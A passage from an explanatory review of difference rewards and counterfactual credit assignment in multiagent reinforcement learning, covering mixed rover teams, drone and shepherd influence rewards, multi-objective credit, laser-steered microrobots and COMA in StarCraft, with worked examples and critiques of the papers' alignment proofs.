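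A critic needs some successes to learn from before it can identify the behaviour that led to them. When six of 15 rovers had to observe together, enough evidently met by chance, and scores rose as the experimenters added rovers. A team of exactly six would have far fewer such meetings to learn from, but D++ can reward the first rover to arrive even before the team has had any success. The early critics also ignored the timing of rewards within a trial. Rockefeller and Tumer later developed a version that uses this information in *Bootstrapped Fitness Critics with Bidirectional Temporal Difference*.

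## Mixed robot teams and robots that help indirectly

D++ fills the empty places at a point with imagined copies of the rover already there. If all rovers are alike, a copy is as good as any other partner. But suppose a point of value V needs one rover with a camera, one with a drill and one with a radar, and the camera rover arrives alone. Adding two copies only puts three cameras at the point, so G and the rover's reward both stay at 0. If the imagined partners were a drill rover and a radar rover instead, the reward would be V/2.

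### Learning which partners to imagine

The simplest remedy is to draw the imagined partners at random from all the types in the team. With two draws from three types, the camera rover has a 22% chance of getting one drill and one radar. With 15 types, the chance of drawing the right pair is below 1%.

Dixit and colleagues instead have each rover learn from experience which types are worth drawing. The estimated probability of type k is

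pₖ = (cₖ + αₖ) / (n + Σ αⱼ),

where cₖ counts the imagined partners of type k that have led to a stepping-stone reward, and n is the total number of partners counted. The α terms express the designer's prior belief and work like successes that the rover had before training began.

Suppose α is 1 for each of the three types, and 12 partners have led to a reward so far: eight drills, three radars and one camera. The estimates are then 60%, 27% and 13%. If the designer had set α to 100 for cameras, the same evidence would leave the camera's estimate at 89%.

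These single estimates don't reflect how uncertain the probabilities are early in training, so Dixit and colleagues compute a distribution of plausible probabilities, called the posterior, and draw the partners from it. With little evidence, the draws vary widely and the rover tries many types. As evidence accumulates, the draws concentrate on types that have worked. The method is named after the two distributions it combines. A multinomial distribution describes how often each type comes up, and a Dirichlet distribution describes the uncertainty about those frequencies.

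The researchers approximate the posterior with a general-purpose sampling algorithm that draws 1,000 samples in each update. For this pair of distributions, adding the counts to the prior gives the exact posterior, so the sampler is useful only if a designer wants to use other distributions.

The main test had ten points and 18 rovers of three types on a 30-by-30-unit map. (One passage in the paper swaps the numbers of rovers and points.) Rovers and points started in new random positions in every trial, and each point needed three observers of certain types. Another test used 27 rovers, 16 points and up to 15 types.

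| How D++ chooses partners | One type | Three types | Up to 15 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the rover | Learned | Failed | Almost 0 beyond nine types |
| Random types | Learned equally well | Learned some coordination | Declined rapidly |
| Learned types | Learned equally well | Learned faster and scored higher | Stayed well ahead |

Dixit and colleagues report that learned partners outperformed random ones by over 40%. With three types of rover, those given the team reward failed, and so did those that used copies of themselves. Copies probably still helped at the few points that accepted three rovers of the same type. If the requirements were drawn evenly, one point in nine would be like this with three types, but only one in 81 with nine types.

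The learned probabilities describe how often each type is useful across the whole map, not which type is needed at a particular point. If 15 types were all needed equally often, even a perfect estimate would be hardly better than drawing types at random. The method's lead therefore depends on some types being needed more often than others.

A bad prior can also cancel the benefit. The rovers learned the true probabilities for three types when they started from an even prior, but with a strong, wrong prior they chose each type about a third of the time, the same as random selection. Dixit and colleagues suggest using what a team learned on one terrain as the prior for a similar one. This could save time, but a confident prior from the wrong terrain would also cancel the benefit.

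Like D++, the method gives up alignment with G. It also adds some noise to the reward. Suppose the camera and drill rovers are both at the point and only the radar is missing. Each of the two can receive V, V/2 or 0 for the same behaviour, depending on which partners it happens to draw. The rovers must also know in advance which types exist.

Real teams may also change from one mission to the next. In *Fitness Shaping For Multiple Teams*, Cook and Tumer (2022) train rovers for every possible line-up by summing each rover's difference rewards over many teams. Nine rovers, for example, can form 84 different teams of six. Cook and Tumer prove alignment by applying the usual argument to each team. But the proof concerns the total over all line-ups, so a change that raises the total can still make one team worse.

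### A drone that scores nothing

In a mixed team, some members may be unable to score. For example, a rover might be able to observe a point but not detect it from a distance, while a drone can detect it but not observe it. G is 1 divided by the rover's distance from the point. If the drone leads the rover to a spot 2 units from the point, G is 0.5.

The usual rover formula computes the drone's difference reward by removing the drone's path and leaving the rover's path unchanged. The rover still ends up 2 units from the point and G is still 0.5, so the drone's reward is 0. It would also be 0 if the drone had led the rover in the wrong direction. The drone therefore can't learn from this reward, even though the rover would never have found the point without the drone.

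Gonzalez, Viswanathan and Tumer (2024), in *Indirect Credit Assignment in a Multiagent System*, propose removing the drone together with the teammates it influenced. If Fᵢ is the set that contains agent i and these teammates, the indirect difference reward is

Dᵢ(indirect) = G(z) − G(z with every agent in Fᵢ replaced by its default).

Removing both the drone and the rover reduces G to 0, so the drone's reward is 0.5. The rover's difference reward is also 0.5. Each gets full credit for the same observation, as each member of a complete trio does in the coupled rover task.

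The experiment used ten simulated shepherds and ten sheep. The sheep followed fixed flocking rules, and only the shepherds learned. G depended on how close the nearest sheep was to each of ten points after 200 time steps, and reached its maximum of 1 if every shepherd brought one sheep to a different point. A shepherd's set Fᵢ contained the sheep that had stayed closest to it.

The shepherds learned by cooperative coevolution, with 50 networks per shepherd, 500 generations and 20 runs for each reward. The ordinary difference reward was always 0 for every shepherd, so they learned nothing from it. They did learn with the team reward, but they learned faster and reached better final scores with the indirect difference reward. The ordinary difference reward usually works better than the team reward. Here the team reward worked better because, although it is noisy, it changes when a shepherd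 guides a sheep well.

Rerunning the simulation without the drone, as in the example with rovers A and B, would also give the drone credit. The rover would wander blindly, G would usually be close to 0, and the drone's ordinary difference reward would be close to 0.5. The shepherd experiment did not test this option, which takes more computation. The indirect reward needs only the recorded paths and a rule for deciding who influenced whom.

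### When the removed set changes

That rule can break alignment. Suppose the designer counts a rover as influenced whenever a drone is close to it. A rover would find a point worth 4 by itself, but the drone can fly to it and lead it to a point worth 3 instead.

| Drone's choice | G | Agents removed | Indirect difference reward | Difference reward with a new simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the rover alone | 4 | Drone | 0 | 0 |
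| Lead the rover to the worse point | 3 | Drone and rover | 3 | −1 |

The drone receives a higher indirect reward for making the team worse off, because it gets credit for everything the rover achieves after the drone approaches it. The new simulation gives the right answer in both rows.

*Influence Based Reward Shaping Without A Heuristic*, a 2025 workshop paper by Gonzalez, Iyer and Tumer, presents a proof that the indirect reward is aligned. The proof assumes that the agent's action doesn't change the subtracted term, and the paper argues that any method of choosing the influenced teammates is acceptable as long as the agent itself is always removed. But in the table, the drone's action changes which agents are removed, and so changes the subtracted term. The proof holds only if the same agents are removed whatever the agent does, so alignment is an assumption for the indirect reward as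 used in practice.

A designer could restore the guarantee by fixing the set in advance and including every teammate the agent might influence. Wolpert and Tumer did something similar in the bar problem when they reset a leader and its two followers as one unit. But if a drone can influence every rover, removing them all makes G 0, so the indirect reward equals the team reward and is just as noisy.

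The misalignment was probably limited in the shepherd experiment. The sheep started near one edge of the map, some distance from the points, so an unguided sheep contributed little to G. A shepherd therefore had little chance to gain credit by taking over a sheep that was already doing well alone.

### Measuring influence instead of defining it

Distance is also a crude sign of influence. A drone may guide a rover from far away, or fly next to it without affecting it. Gonzalez and colleagues want to replace the distance rule with a measure called causal influence, which compares what a teammate does after the agent's actual move with what it would do on average over all the moves the agent could have made:

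influence = Σ p(a | move) · log[p(a | move) / p(a)],

where the sum runs over the teammate's possible actions a, and p(a) is the average over the agent's possible moves. If the rover's actions don't depend on the drone's move, the influence is 0. Suppose the rover is equally likely to go in any of four directions on average, but goes north 90% of the time after the drone has moved north. The influence of that move is then about 0.95, using natural logarithms. If this is above a threshold, the rover joins the drone's set Fᵢ.

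Other researchers had used this measure directly as a bonus, which encourages an agent to influence its teammates whether or not that helps the team. The indirect difference reward uses it only to choose whom to remove. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that agents can then gain only from influence that raises the team reward. The example with the points worth 4 and 3 contradicts this, because the drone still receives a reward of 3 there even though its influence is strong and harmful.

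To test whether influence can be measured at all, the experimenters used a drone and a rover that had already learned to work together. The rover had to come within 5 units of a point placed 10 units from their starting position in a random direction. Its sensors could detect only the drone, and only within 5 units. The experimenters ran 50 trials with the drone free to move, then repeated them with the point in the same places and the drone frozen at the starting position.

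The rover's behaviour depended on the drone. The free drone guided the rover to the point in every trial. With the drone frozen, the rover stayed near the start, repeating the same four actions and moving back and forth between four positions.

This is an early result. The team had learned with an indirect difference reward based on the distance rule, so the experimenters already knew it was well coordinated. The experimenters have not yet used causal influence during training, when it may be harder to measure because untrained agents act almost at random. Someone also still has to choose the threshold, even though the paper describes the method as free of hand-written rules.

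Influence is even harder to detect when it consists of not doing something. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards give the example of a neighbour who leaves a parking space free. The driver who takes the space benefits without seeing the neighbour's decision, and no rule based on distance would connect the two. An ordinary difference reward with fixed paths also has trouble, because if the neighbour takes the space, removing the neighbour from the record still leaves the other driver circling the block. In *Multi-Agent RL with Invisible Collaborators*, Qiao, Cao and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, in which physical constraints keep agents from coordinating directly with those they depend on.

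### Several objectives at once

A mixed team often has more than one goal, such as observing two kinds of points. A designer can combine the goals into a single G by giving each a weight, as in earlier uses of difference rewards, but must then choose the weights before knowing which trade-offs are possible.

The alternative is to evolve many teams and keep a range of trade-offs. A team belongs to the Pareto front if no other team does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Hypervolume is one measure of a front's quality. With two objectives, it is the area of all score pairs that at least one team on the front matches or exceeds, measured from a reference point such as (0, 0).

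Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, in *Multi-Objective Credit Assignment for Multiagent Systems*, apply the difference reward to the hypervolume. They replace one member of one team with a default rover that never leaves its starting position, then subtract the new hypervolume from the original.

Suppose three teams score (2, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 2), for a hypervolume of 52. Without a certain rover, the middle team would score (6, 3) and the hypervolume would be 40, so this rover's credit is 12. Now add a fourth team that scores (5, 7), close to the middle team's trade-off. The rover drives as before and its team's scores would drop just as much without it, but its credit falls to 3 because the fourth team covers most of the area the rover had added. The reward measures what a rover adds to the whole collection of teams, so it depends partly on how unusual its team's trade-off is.

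Neither this paper nor a later summary proves that the reward is aligned with the hypervolume. The usual proof applies only while no team moves onto or off the front. Even then, the reward is aligned with the hypervolume and not with either objective alone, so a rover may increase its reward by giving up some of one objective for more of the other.

The experiments had ten rovers per team, 100 teams, 600 generations and two worlds. In the easy world, points were dense and paid repeatedly. The hard world was larger, and one of its two kinds of points paid only once. Thakar and colleagues compared three methods over five runs each:

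| Method | Easy world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II, a standard algorithm that selects whole teams | Clearly worst | Clearly worst |
| Same hypervolume as credit for every rover on a front | Clearly best | Close second |
| Difference in hypervolume for each rover | Second | Slightly ahead |

The method in the middle row gives individual rovers no separate credit, yet it also beat NSGA-II in both worlds. Most of the gain over NSGA-II must therefore come from something else, probably the way the two newer methods form teams. They choose each member separately, so a new team can draw on up to ten parent teams, while NSGA-II combines whole teams. Thakar and colleagues suspect that individual credit was too weak a signal in the easy world, where many kinds of behaviour worked well.

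Later results were more favourable. *Towards Multiagent Coordination under Multiple Objectives and Sparse Rewards* (Thakar, 2026) reports improvements of up to 20% in rover tasks where rewards are rare. In one example, the most valuable points were in the centre and required all the rovers at the same time. A team trained with the multi-objective difference reward found them and scored 19.5 and 16.5 on the two objectives, while a team trained with a simplified version of the algorithm scored 15.5 on both.

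To use hypervolume, a designer has to know the worst score a team could get, because the reference point must lie below it. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and the method has to repeat it for every member of every team.

### Rewarding exploration

All these methods compute some value of G, or of several objectives, with and without an agent. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) instead compares what the team has seen with and without the agent. Its method is meant for tasks where G is almost always 0 early in training and agents that explore independently tend to search the same places.

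The default here is to have seen nothing new. For each agent, the method compares the likelihood of its current observation with the likelihood of its previous one, given what its teammates observe now:

r = log p(current observation | teammates) − log p(previous observation | teammates).

The method estimates these likelihoods by using a fixed random network to compress every observation to four numbers, which it stores for the whole team. It sets a search radius from the combined observations of all agents, and this is the only way teammates affect the result. It then counts how many of the agent's own past observations lie within this radius of the current observation, and does the same for the previous one. A higher count means the observation is more familiar.

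According to the paper, an agent should earn more when its observation fits the team's joint behaviour better than the default does. But the algorithm reverses the sign of r before turning it into a positive bonus. A rover that moves from an observation with nine neighbours to one with two neighbours gets a bonus of 1.56, while the opposite move earns 0.23. As written, the algorithm therefore rewards unfamiliar observations, which is closer to ordinary novelty seeking than you would expect from the paper's explanation.

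The rover experiments compared this bonus with one that rewards each rover for making its own observations more varied. Each bonus was added to the team reward, and the results are averages over ten runs.

| Task | Rovers | Observers needed | Bonus for each rover's own variety | Counterfactual bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two distant points | 6, 8 or 10 | 3, 4 or 5 | Moderate scores | Higher scores |
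| One distant point | 3, 4, 5 or 6 | All of them | Failed | High scores |

The one-point task is especially hard because every rover has to reach the point, and the team reward is either 0 or 1. Combining the two bonuses sped up early learning and often raised scores further in the two-point task, but helped less in the one-point task. The counterfactual bonus also did better in three games in which three cooperating agents faced an adversary.

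Part of the success in the rover task may come from an extra weight, which multiplies the bonus by a point's value when a rover is within observation range of that point. A rover that arrives alone can therefore be rewarded before its partners come, much as with D++, although the reward doesn't depend on how many partners are missing. The experiments didn't include D++ or an ordinary difference reward, so they don't show whether the new comparison works better than either.

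This method is not aligned with G, and the paper doesn't claim that it is. The bonus depends on the agent's own observations and can reach 5 at every step before the weight is applied. Completing the task with one point brings a reward of 1 at the end of 50 steps. An agent can therefore earn more by continuing to explore than by staying where the team needs it. The estimates also become less accurate as the team grows, because each extra rover adds four numbers to the combined observation and past observations become too sparse to compare.

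## Microrobots pushing a load: a physical experiment

The earlier experiments with rovers, drones and shepherds were all simulations, where the designer knows exactly how everything moves. In *Counterfactual rewards promote collective transport using individually controlled swarm microrobots* (2024), Heuthe, Panizon and colleagues used a difference reward to train real robots. Each robot is a sphere 6 micrometres across, and together they push a rod 100 micrometres long that is too large for one robot to move effectively.

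### Spheres steered by a laser

The robots are silica spheres with a thin carbon cap on one half. They lie in a mixture of water and lutidine, an organic liquid, a few degrees below the temperature at which the two liquids separate. When a laser heats the cap, the mixture around it separates and moves the sphere. A laser spot at the back of the cap drives the robot forwards, and two spots of different strength, one on each side, make it turn. A camera tracks all the robots, and the laser scans across them fast enough to drive up to 200 at once.

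The robots carry no sensors or computers. A program outside the liquid uses the camera images to work out what each robot would perceive, then picks one of four actions for it: go forward, turn left, turn right or stay. Each action lasts ten seconds. Going forward moves a robot by about its own diameter, and a turn rotates it by 36°.

In the first task, a robot perceives only the half circle in front of it, divided into five cones. For each cone, the program divides the robot diameter by the distance to each other robot there, adds up the results, and caps the total at 1. With a diameter of 6 micrometres, two robots at distances of 12 and 24 micrometres give 6/12 + 6/24 = 0.75. Another five numbers describe the rod in the same way. A small neural network turns these ten numbers into an action. All robots share one network, each with its own ten inputs, and they don't communicate.

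Random collisions with the liquid's molecules shift a robot by about a tenth of its diameter during an action. They affect its direction more, with a spread of about 30° after a single forward action. Robots also stick to each other and to the rod for a while when they touch, and then turn unpredictably. The experimenters couldn't avoid this, because a robot has to touch the rod to push it.

### Replaying ten seconds without one robot

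In the first task, the robots had to rotate the rod. The system objective for each ten-second interval was the angle P by which the rod turned, in either direction.

The experimenters could measure P, but they couldn't repeat the same ten seconds without one of the robots. Instead, a computer simulated the interval from the recorded starting positions, once with all the robots and once without each of them. Robot i's reward was

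rᵢ = β · [P − S₋ᵢ · P/S],

where S is the simulated rotation with all robots, S₋ᵢ is the simulated rotation without robot i, and β is a constant that keeps most rewards between 0 and 1. The factor P/S corrects for systematic errors in the simulation.

For example, suppose the real rod turned by 2°, but the simulation with all robots predicts 2.5°. With β = 1, the rewards for three of the robots would be:

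| Robot | Simulated rotation without it | Reward without the correction | Reward with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the right way | 2.0° | 0 | 0.4 |
| Far from the rod | 2.5° | −0.5 | 0 |
| Pushes the wrong way | 3.0° | −1.0 | −0.4 |

Without the correction, the robot far from the rod would lose half a point because of the simulation's error.

The formula can also be written as rᵢ = β · (P/S) · (S − S₋ᵢ). The simulation alone determines how the robots' rewards compare with one another, and the measurement only sets their overall size. The correction weakens the alignment proof, because the subtracted term now contains P, which depends on the robot's own action. The reward is exactly aligned with P only if the simulation is wrong by the same factor whatever the robot does. The ratio P/S can also become very large when the simulated rotation is close to zero.

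The simulation uses a simple model of motion. At this size, the liquid's drag stops a robot almost as soon as nothing drives it, so its speed depends only on the forces at that moment. The model doesn't accurately reproduce what happens when robots touch, but it only has to predict ten seconds of motion. A robot moves at most about its own diameter in that time, so the simulated positions stay close to the real ones. The robots also choose their actions at the start of the interval, so a missing neighbour couldn't change any robot's decision partway through.

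In a longer simulation, the simulated robots would soon diverge from the real ones. A spread of 30° corresponds to a standard deviation of about 13° per action. If these errors are independent, their combined standard deviation reaches about 100° after 60 actions, or ten minutes, and a simulated robot could then be facing almost any direction.

The model leaves out random motion, although the real robots move randomly a great deal. If the two simulations had different random motion, their results would differ even when the missing robot was nowhere near the rod, and that robot would be rewarded or penalised for chance. Without random motion, the two simulations give the same rotation when the robot is that far away, so its reward is exactly zero. Noise in the real interval still affects P, but it makes all the rewards larger or smaller together.

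### Forty episodes to turn a rod

Heuthe and colleagues trained groups of 30 to 35 real robots with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward a robot can expect from its current situation. Actions that lead to more reward than estimated become more likely, and PPO limits how much the policy can change in one update. The experimenters updated both networks after every 60 actions. Because the robots share a network, 30 of them provide 1,800 actions to learn from in ten minutes.

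At first the robots moved at random, but some bumped into the rod, turned it slightly and received a reward. The rovers that had to observe a point together got no such early reward, because they earned nothing when too few of them observed it. After about ten episodes, the robots had learned to approach the rod. From the 20th episode on, they gathered at both ends and pushed from opposite sides. Rotation speed rose quickly until about the 40th episode and then levelled off. If each episode lasted ten minutes, reaching that point took less than seven hours of robot time.

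The average reward rose with the rotation speed, and Heuthe and colleagues conclude that the reward accurately measures each robot's contribution. This correlation is weak evidence because every reward contains P as a factor. Rewards would therefore tend to rise with the rod's speed even if the simulation divided the credit badly.

### Three rewards, compared in simulation

Heuthe and colleagues compared the difference reward with two alternatives by training simulated robots on the same task with each of the three. One alternative was a team reward proportional to the rod's rotation speed. The other was a hand-designed reward equal to the torque each robot applied, calculated from its position and direction. Torque is the turning effect of a push, and the same push produces more torque further from the rod's centre.

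The experimenters also varied the friction that resists the rod's rotation, because the best place to push depends on it. Suppose N robots push at a distance x from the centre. Each pushes with force f when the rod is still, and the force falls to zero as the rod's surface there approaches the robot's top speed v. If F is the friction coefficient, the rod turns at a speed of

ω = N·f·x / (F + N·f·x²/v),

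which is highest at x = √(F·v/(N·f)). The best distance from the centre therefore grows with the square root of the friction, as Heuthe and colleagues also found. With high friction, the robots need the long lever at the ends. With low friction, the ends would soon be moving as fast as the robots can swim, so it is better to push closer to the centre.

They trained five groups for each combination of three rewards and six friction values, 90 groups in all.

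| Reward | Where the robots pushed | Learning | Rotation speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | Near the best position for each friction value | Faster than with the team reward | Highest at all six friction values |
| Team reward | Moved outwards with friction, but less than it should | Slow | Lower |
| Torque | Always at the ends | Fast | Lower, similar to the team reward |

The torque reward teaches robots quickly because each robot controls most of its own reward, but torque is only a means of turning the rod. A designer who had worked out the best position could write a better reward, but would have to start again for another rod or task. The difference reward needs only a definition of P and a model of the robots' motion. The other two rewards don't need the model.

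These simulations were probably an easier test for the difference reward than the real experiment. The simulated robots moved according to equations the experimenters wrote, so a second simulation could predict their motion well. The simulation results show that the difference reward beats the team reward when the model is good, and the hardware training shows that robots can learn with a worse model. Neither result shows how large the advantage is on hardware.

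### Moving the rod to a target

In the second task, the robots had to push the rod into a target area 50 micrometres away and turn it to the correct angle. They could now perceive all directions, divided into ten cones, and had an extra set of inputs for the target. The experimenters divided the rod and the target each into 60 segments and measured the average distance between matching segments. P was the reduction in this distance during an interval. Over an episode, the values of P add up to the total reduction, so the team gains nothing overall by pushing the rod away and bringing it back.

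Every robot also received a bonus of 500 when the average distance fell below 8 micrometres. This team reward was hundreds of times as large as an ordinary reward, so the transport result does not test the difference reward alone.

Training on the real robots would have taken too long, so Heuthe and colleagues trained the policy in simulation and transferred it to them. They report a success rate of more than 90% within 3,000 actions. They consider training in simulation less than ideal because the simulation simplifies the real system.

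The robots turned the rod by pushing its ends from opposite sides, and moved it sideways by gathering along one side. To move it lengthwise, they slid along its surface and dragged it by friction, which worked poorly because the rod is so thin. They usually moved the rod sideways first and began to turn it about 25 micrometres from the target. In 200 simulated episodes where the rod started in line with the target, they turned it out of line, moved it to the target at an angle and turned it back, although they could have pushed it straight in.

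### Other group sizes and faulty commands

A policy trained with about 35 robots rotated the rod equally well with 20. Nine robots turned the rod about half as fast because they couldn't apply enough torque. Performance also fell when the group was more than twice its original size, because robots that couldn't reach a useful position got in the way of those that could. In another demonstration, three teams turned three rods at the same time, each in its own direction.

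To test robustness, the experimenters replaced some of the robots' chosen actions with random ones, without retraining. Performance hardly changed with up to 20% random actions. With 50%, the rod still turned at 30% of its original speed, and with 70% or more the robots could no longer do the task. If all four actions are equally likely, a random choice matches the intended one a quarter of the time, so 20% random actions means about 15% wrong actions.

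At each step, the experimenters picked different robots to act randomly, because permanently faulty robots would drift away and leave a smaller group of working ones. The test therefore covers only brief control errors. A robot that broke down while stuck to the rod could block the others for much longer. These tests didn't include a group trained with the team reward, so the robustness may also come from having many interchangeable robots, whatever reward trained them.

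### What short intervals leave out

The hardware experiment mainly adds evidence that the comparison can be useful even when its model is wrong. The real robots stuck together and spun in ways the model didn't capture, but they still learned to cooperate in a few hours. In a simulation, an experimenter can make the difference reward exact by using the same model for the world and for the comparison.

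The reward measures only the ten seconds after an action, so it captures the immediate effect of pushing a rod but can miss help that only matters later. Suppose a robot moves aside so that a neighbour can reach the rod a minute later. The robot gets no credit when the neighbour starts pushing, because the comparison then starts from positions in which the robot has already moved aside. PPO passes credit back from later rewards to earlier actions, but only from the robot's own rewards. In the rotation task, a reward 14 actions later counts about half as much as an immediate one. In the transport task, which used a longer horizon, the weight falls to about half after 69 actions.

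In air traffic, where effects can take hours to appear, small errors in the model would have far more time to grow.

The system also depends on a camera that sees every robot. Once trained, the robots no longer need the reward, but they still need the camera and laser to perceive and move. Heuthe and colleagues consider the system unsuitable for many medical uses, such as delivering drugs inside the body, because lasers don't reach far into tissue. They suggest small laboratory devices instead, although a press release on AlphaGalileo (2024) mentions medicine among the possible uses.

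### Robots that estimate the difference with a clock

Larger robots that work without an overhead camera have to estimate the comparison themselves. *Swarms can be rational* (Kaminka, 2025) reviews 15 years of experiments with such robots, in simulation and on hardware. The hardware included AIBO robot dogs that collected cans and small robots called Krembots that searched for objects. The AIBO rewards ignored each robot's effect on the others, and the later Krembot rewards approximated it.

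The robots already know how to do their task and only learn how to deal with collisions. Each robot chooses from a set of ready-made avoidance methods, then measures how long it spends avoiding the collision and how long it works before the next one. In Kaminka's model, G increases with working time and decreases with avoidance time. If the collision would not have happened without robot i, its difference reward is

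Dᵢ = β·Wᵢ − α·Cᵢ − Σ (α + β)·Cⱼ,

where W is working time, C is avoidance time, and the sum runs over the other robots. β is the value of a second of work, and α is the cost of a second of avoidance. The last term charges robot i for the time the others lost.

A robot can't measure how long the others took, so it assumes that each robot it can sense took the same time that it usually takes. This estimate can change which action looks best. Suppose two robots meet at the entrance to their base, the next collision is 30 seconds away, and α and β are both 1. The first robot can push on or back off, and its past collisions took 4 seconds on average.

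| First robot's choice | Its avoidance time | Other robot's avoidance time | G | Exact D | Estimated D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push on | 2 s | 10 s | 36 | 6 | 18 |
| Back off | 6 s | 1 s | 46 | 16 | 10 |

The exact reward is 10 points higher for backing off than for pushing on, the same as the gain in G. The estimated reward is higher for pushing on because the robot doesn't detect that it has left the other one stuck.

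Even so, Kaminka reports that learning with these time-based rewards consistently beat hand-tuned collision methods, and that versions that approximated the effect on others did better than those that ignored it. He acknowledges that the estimate has no formal basis and that nobody has proved the robots will reach the best outcome. The most recent version, which uses the formula above, ran on simulated Krembots and covers only robots that get in each other's way. He leaves tasks such as carrying an object together, which the microrobots had to do, for future work.

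Real robots also had trouble telling a wall from another robot, though only a collision with a robot should start a new comparison. When the robots' program for doing the task was ineffective, some learned to move around without achieving anything, because the reward counted that time as work.

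## StarCraft units: learning the comparison from experience

The microrobots' rewards came from a model of how the robots and the rod move. In some tasks, a designer has no such model and no formula for G, only the score that the team actually received. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues studied this problem with battles in the strategy game StarCraft. Their method, counterfactual multi-agent (COMA) policy gradients, trains a neural network to predict the team's future reward and uses its predictions for the comparison.

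StarCraft battles involve chance, and an experimenter can't return the game to an arbitrary moment and replay it with one unit acting differently. The experimenter therefore can't compute an exact difference reward, even though the battle runs on a computer.

In the experiments, each unit had its own controller. Teams of three marines, five marines, five wraiths (a type of aircraft), or two dragoons and three zealots fought an identical team run by the game's built-in program. Units could move, attack a particular enemy, stop or do nothing. They saw only as far as their weapons reached, and couldn't tell a dead enemy from one out of range. A team following a hand-written rule that made all units attack the same enemy won 98% of the five-marine battles with a full view, but 66% with the restricted view.

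All units received the same reward at each step, equal to the damage the team inflicted minus half the damage it took. Each kill added 10 points, and a win added 200 plus the team's remaining health.

### One critic for the whole team

COMA trains the units together, using a program that has access to the whole battlefield and every unit's action. In battle, each unit chooses actions based only on what it has seen and done.

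The critic is a network that estimates Q(s, u), the total reward the team can expect if the units take the joint action u in state s and follow their current policies from then on. Training repeats these steps:

1. The units fight, and the program records the states, actions and rewards.
2. The critic adjusts its estimates towards the rewards that followed, combined with its own estimates for later states.
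3. For each unit at each moment, the critic estimates Q for every action the unit could have taken, with the other units' actions held fixed.
4. The program averages these values, weighted by the unit's current action probabilities, and subtracts the average from the value of the action the unit took.
5. The unit's policy shifts towards actions for which the result is positive and away from those for which it is negative.

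The average in step 4 is the baseline, and the result of the subtraction is the advantage:

Aᵢ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(uᵢ′)·Q(s, u₋ᵢ + uᵢ′),

where the sum runs over unit i's possible actions uᵢ′, and πᵢ(uᵢ′) is the probability that it takes each of them. This is the aristocrat utility with the critic's estimate in place of G. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accordingly describes COMA as computing a difference reward from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment.

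Suppose a marine attacks with probability 25% and retreats otherwise. Given what its teammates are doing, the critic estimates a Q of 10 for attacking and 4 for retreating. The baseline is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5, so the advantage is 4.5 for attacking and −1.5 for retreating.

Now suppose the teammates concentrate their fire on one enemy, which raises both Q values by 20. The baseline also rises by 20, so the advantages stay the same. A baseline shared by all units wouldn't adjust for the teammates' actions. If they concentrate their fire half the time, the shared baseline would be the average value of the state, 15.5. A marine that retreats while they do so would get 24 − 15.5 = 8.5, a positive score for a poor choice.

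COMA holds the teammates' actions fixed only for the current step. Its Q estimate includes how all the agents then react to the new situation. The rover formula kept the other rovers' entire paths fixed.

The critic takes the teammates' actions as inputs and has one output for each action of the unit it is evaluating. Five units with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, but the critic needs only ten outputs.

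### Why the baseline leaves the average update unchanged

Policy gradient methods, including COMA, change the policy by the advantage times ∇log π(uᵢ), the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. Write b for the baseline. Its average contribution to the update is minus

Σ π(uᵢ)·∇log π(uᵢ)·b = b·Σ ∇π(uᵢ) = b·∇1 = 0.

The first step uses the identity π·∇log π = ∇π. The sum is then zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes cancel. This holds as long as b doesn't depend on the action the unit took, which is the same condition as in the alignment proof for difference rewards.

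In the marine's case, let p be the probability of attacking. The derivative of log p is 1/p = 4, and that of log(1 − p) is −1/(1 − p) = −4/3. Multiplying these by Q or by the advantage gives the following updates to p:

| Marine's action | Probability | Update using Q | Update using the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 25% | 40 | 18 |
| Retreat | 75% | −5.3 | 2 |
| Average | – | 6 | 6 |

Both versions make attacking more likely at the same average rate. But the standard deviation of a single update is about 20 with Q and 7 with the advantage, so the advantage version needs fewer battles to find the right direction.

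Changing action probabilities made the aristocrat utility awkward to use, but they cause no problem here because the baseline's average effect on the update is zero whatever the probabilities are.

Foerster and colleagues prove that the method converges to a local optimum under standard assumptions, including that the critic has a suitable form and learns faster than the policies.

### The results of 2017

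Foerster and colleagues trained each method 35 times on each map. The table shows average win percentages after training. "Separate critics" gives the better of two versions in which each unit's critic used only that unit's own observations and actions. "Shared baseline" uses COMA's central critic but subtracts the average value of the state.

| Team | Hand-written rule | Separate critics | Central critic, shared baseline | COMA |
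|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 39 | 47 |

COMA had the highest average win rate of the learning methods, but on three of the four maps, most of its lead over separate critics came from its central critic. The counterfactual baseline added 4 to 10 percentage points. With three marines, the 4-point gain is within the margin of error. With the mixed team, the hand-written rule won more often than the average COMA team.

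The paper also describes COMA's best teams as competitive with controllers that had a full view of the battlefield. This is true of the marines and wraiths, but the best mixed team won 65% of its battles, compared with 90% for the strongest published controller.

Researchers have since moved to harder tests and other training methods. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses two versions of SMAC, a StarCraft II benchmark, and includes COMA as a baseline. Its method builds on MAPPO, which combines a central critic with PPO, the algorithm that trained the microrobots. Standard MAPPO has no separate counterfactual baseline for each agent.

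### Learning the reward instead of the future

COMA's comparison is only as accurate as its critic, which has to estimate long-run value, and that is hard to learn. Suppose a marine's shot always brings an immediate reward of 3. If its teammates are playing badly, the team can expect another 10 points later in the battle, so the correct Q is 13. Once the teammates improve, the team can expect another 20, so the correct Q is 23, although the shot is the same. The critic also learns partly from its own estimates of later rewards, so its errors can feed back into its training.

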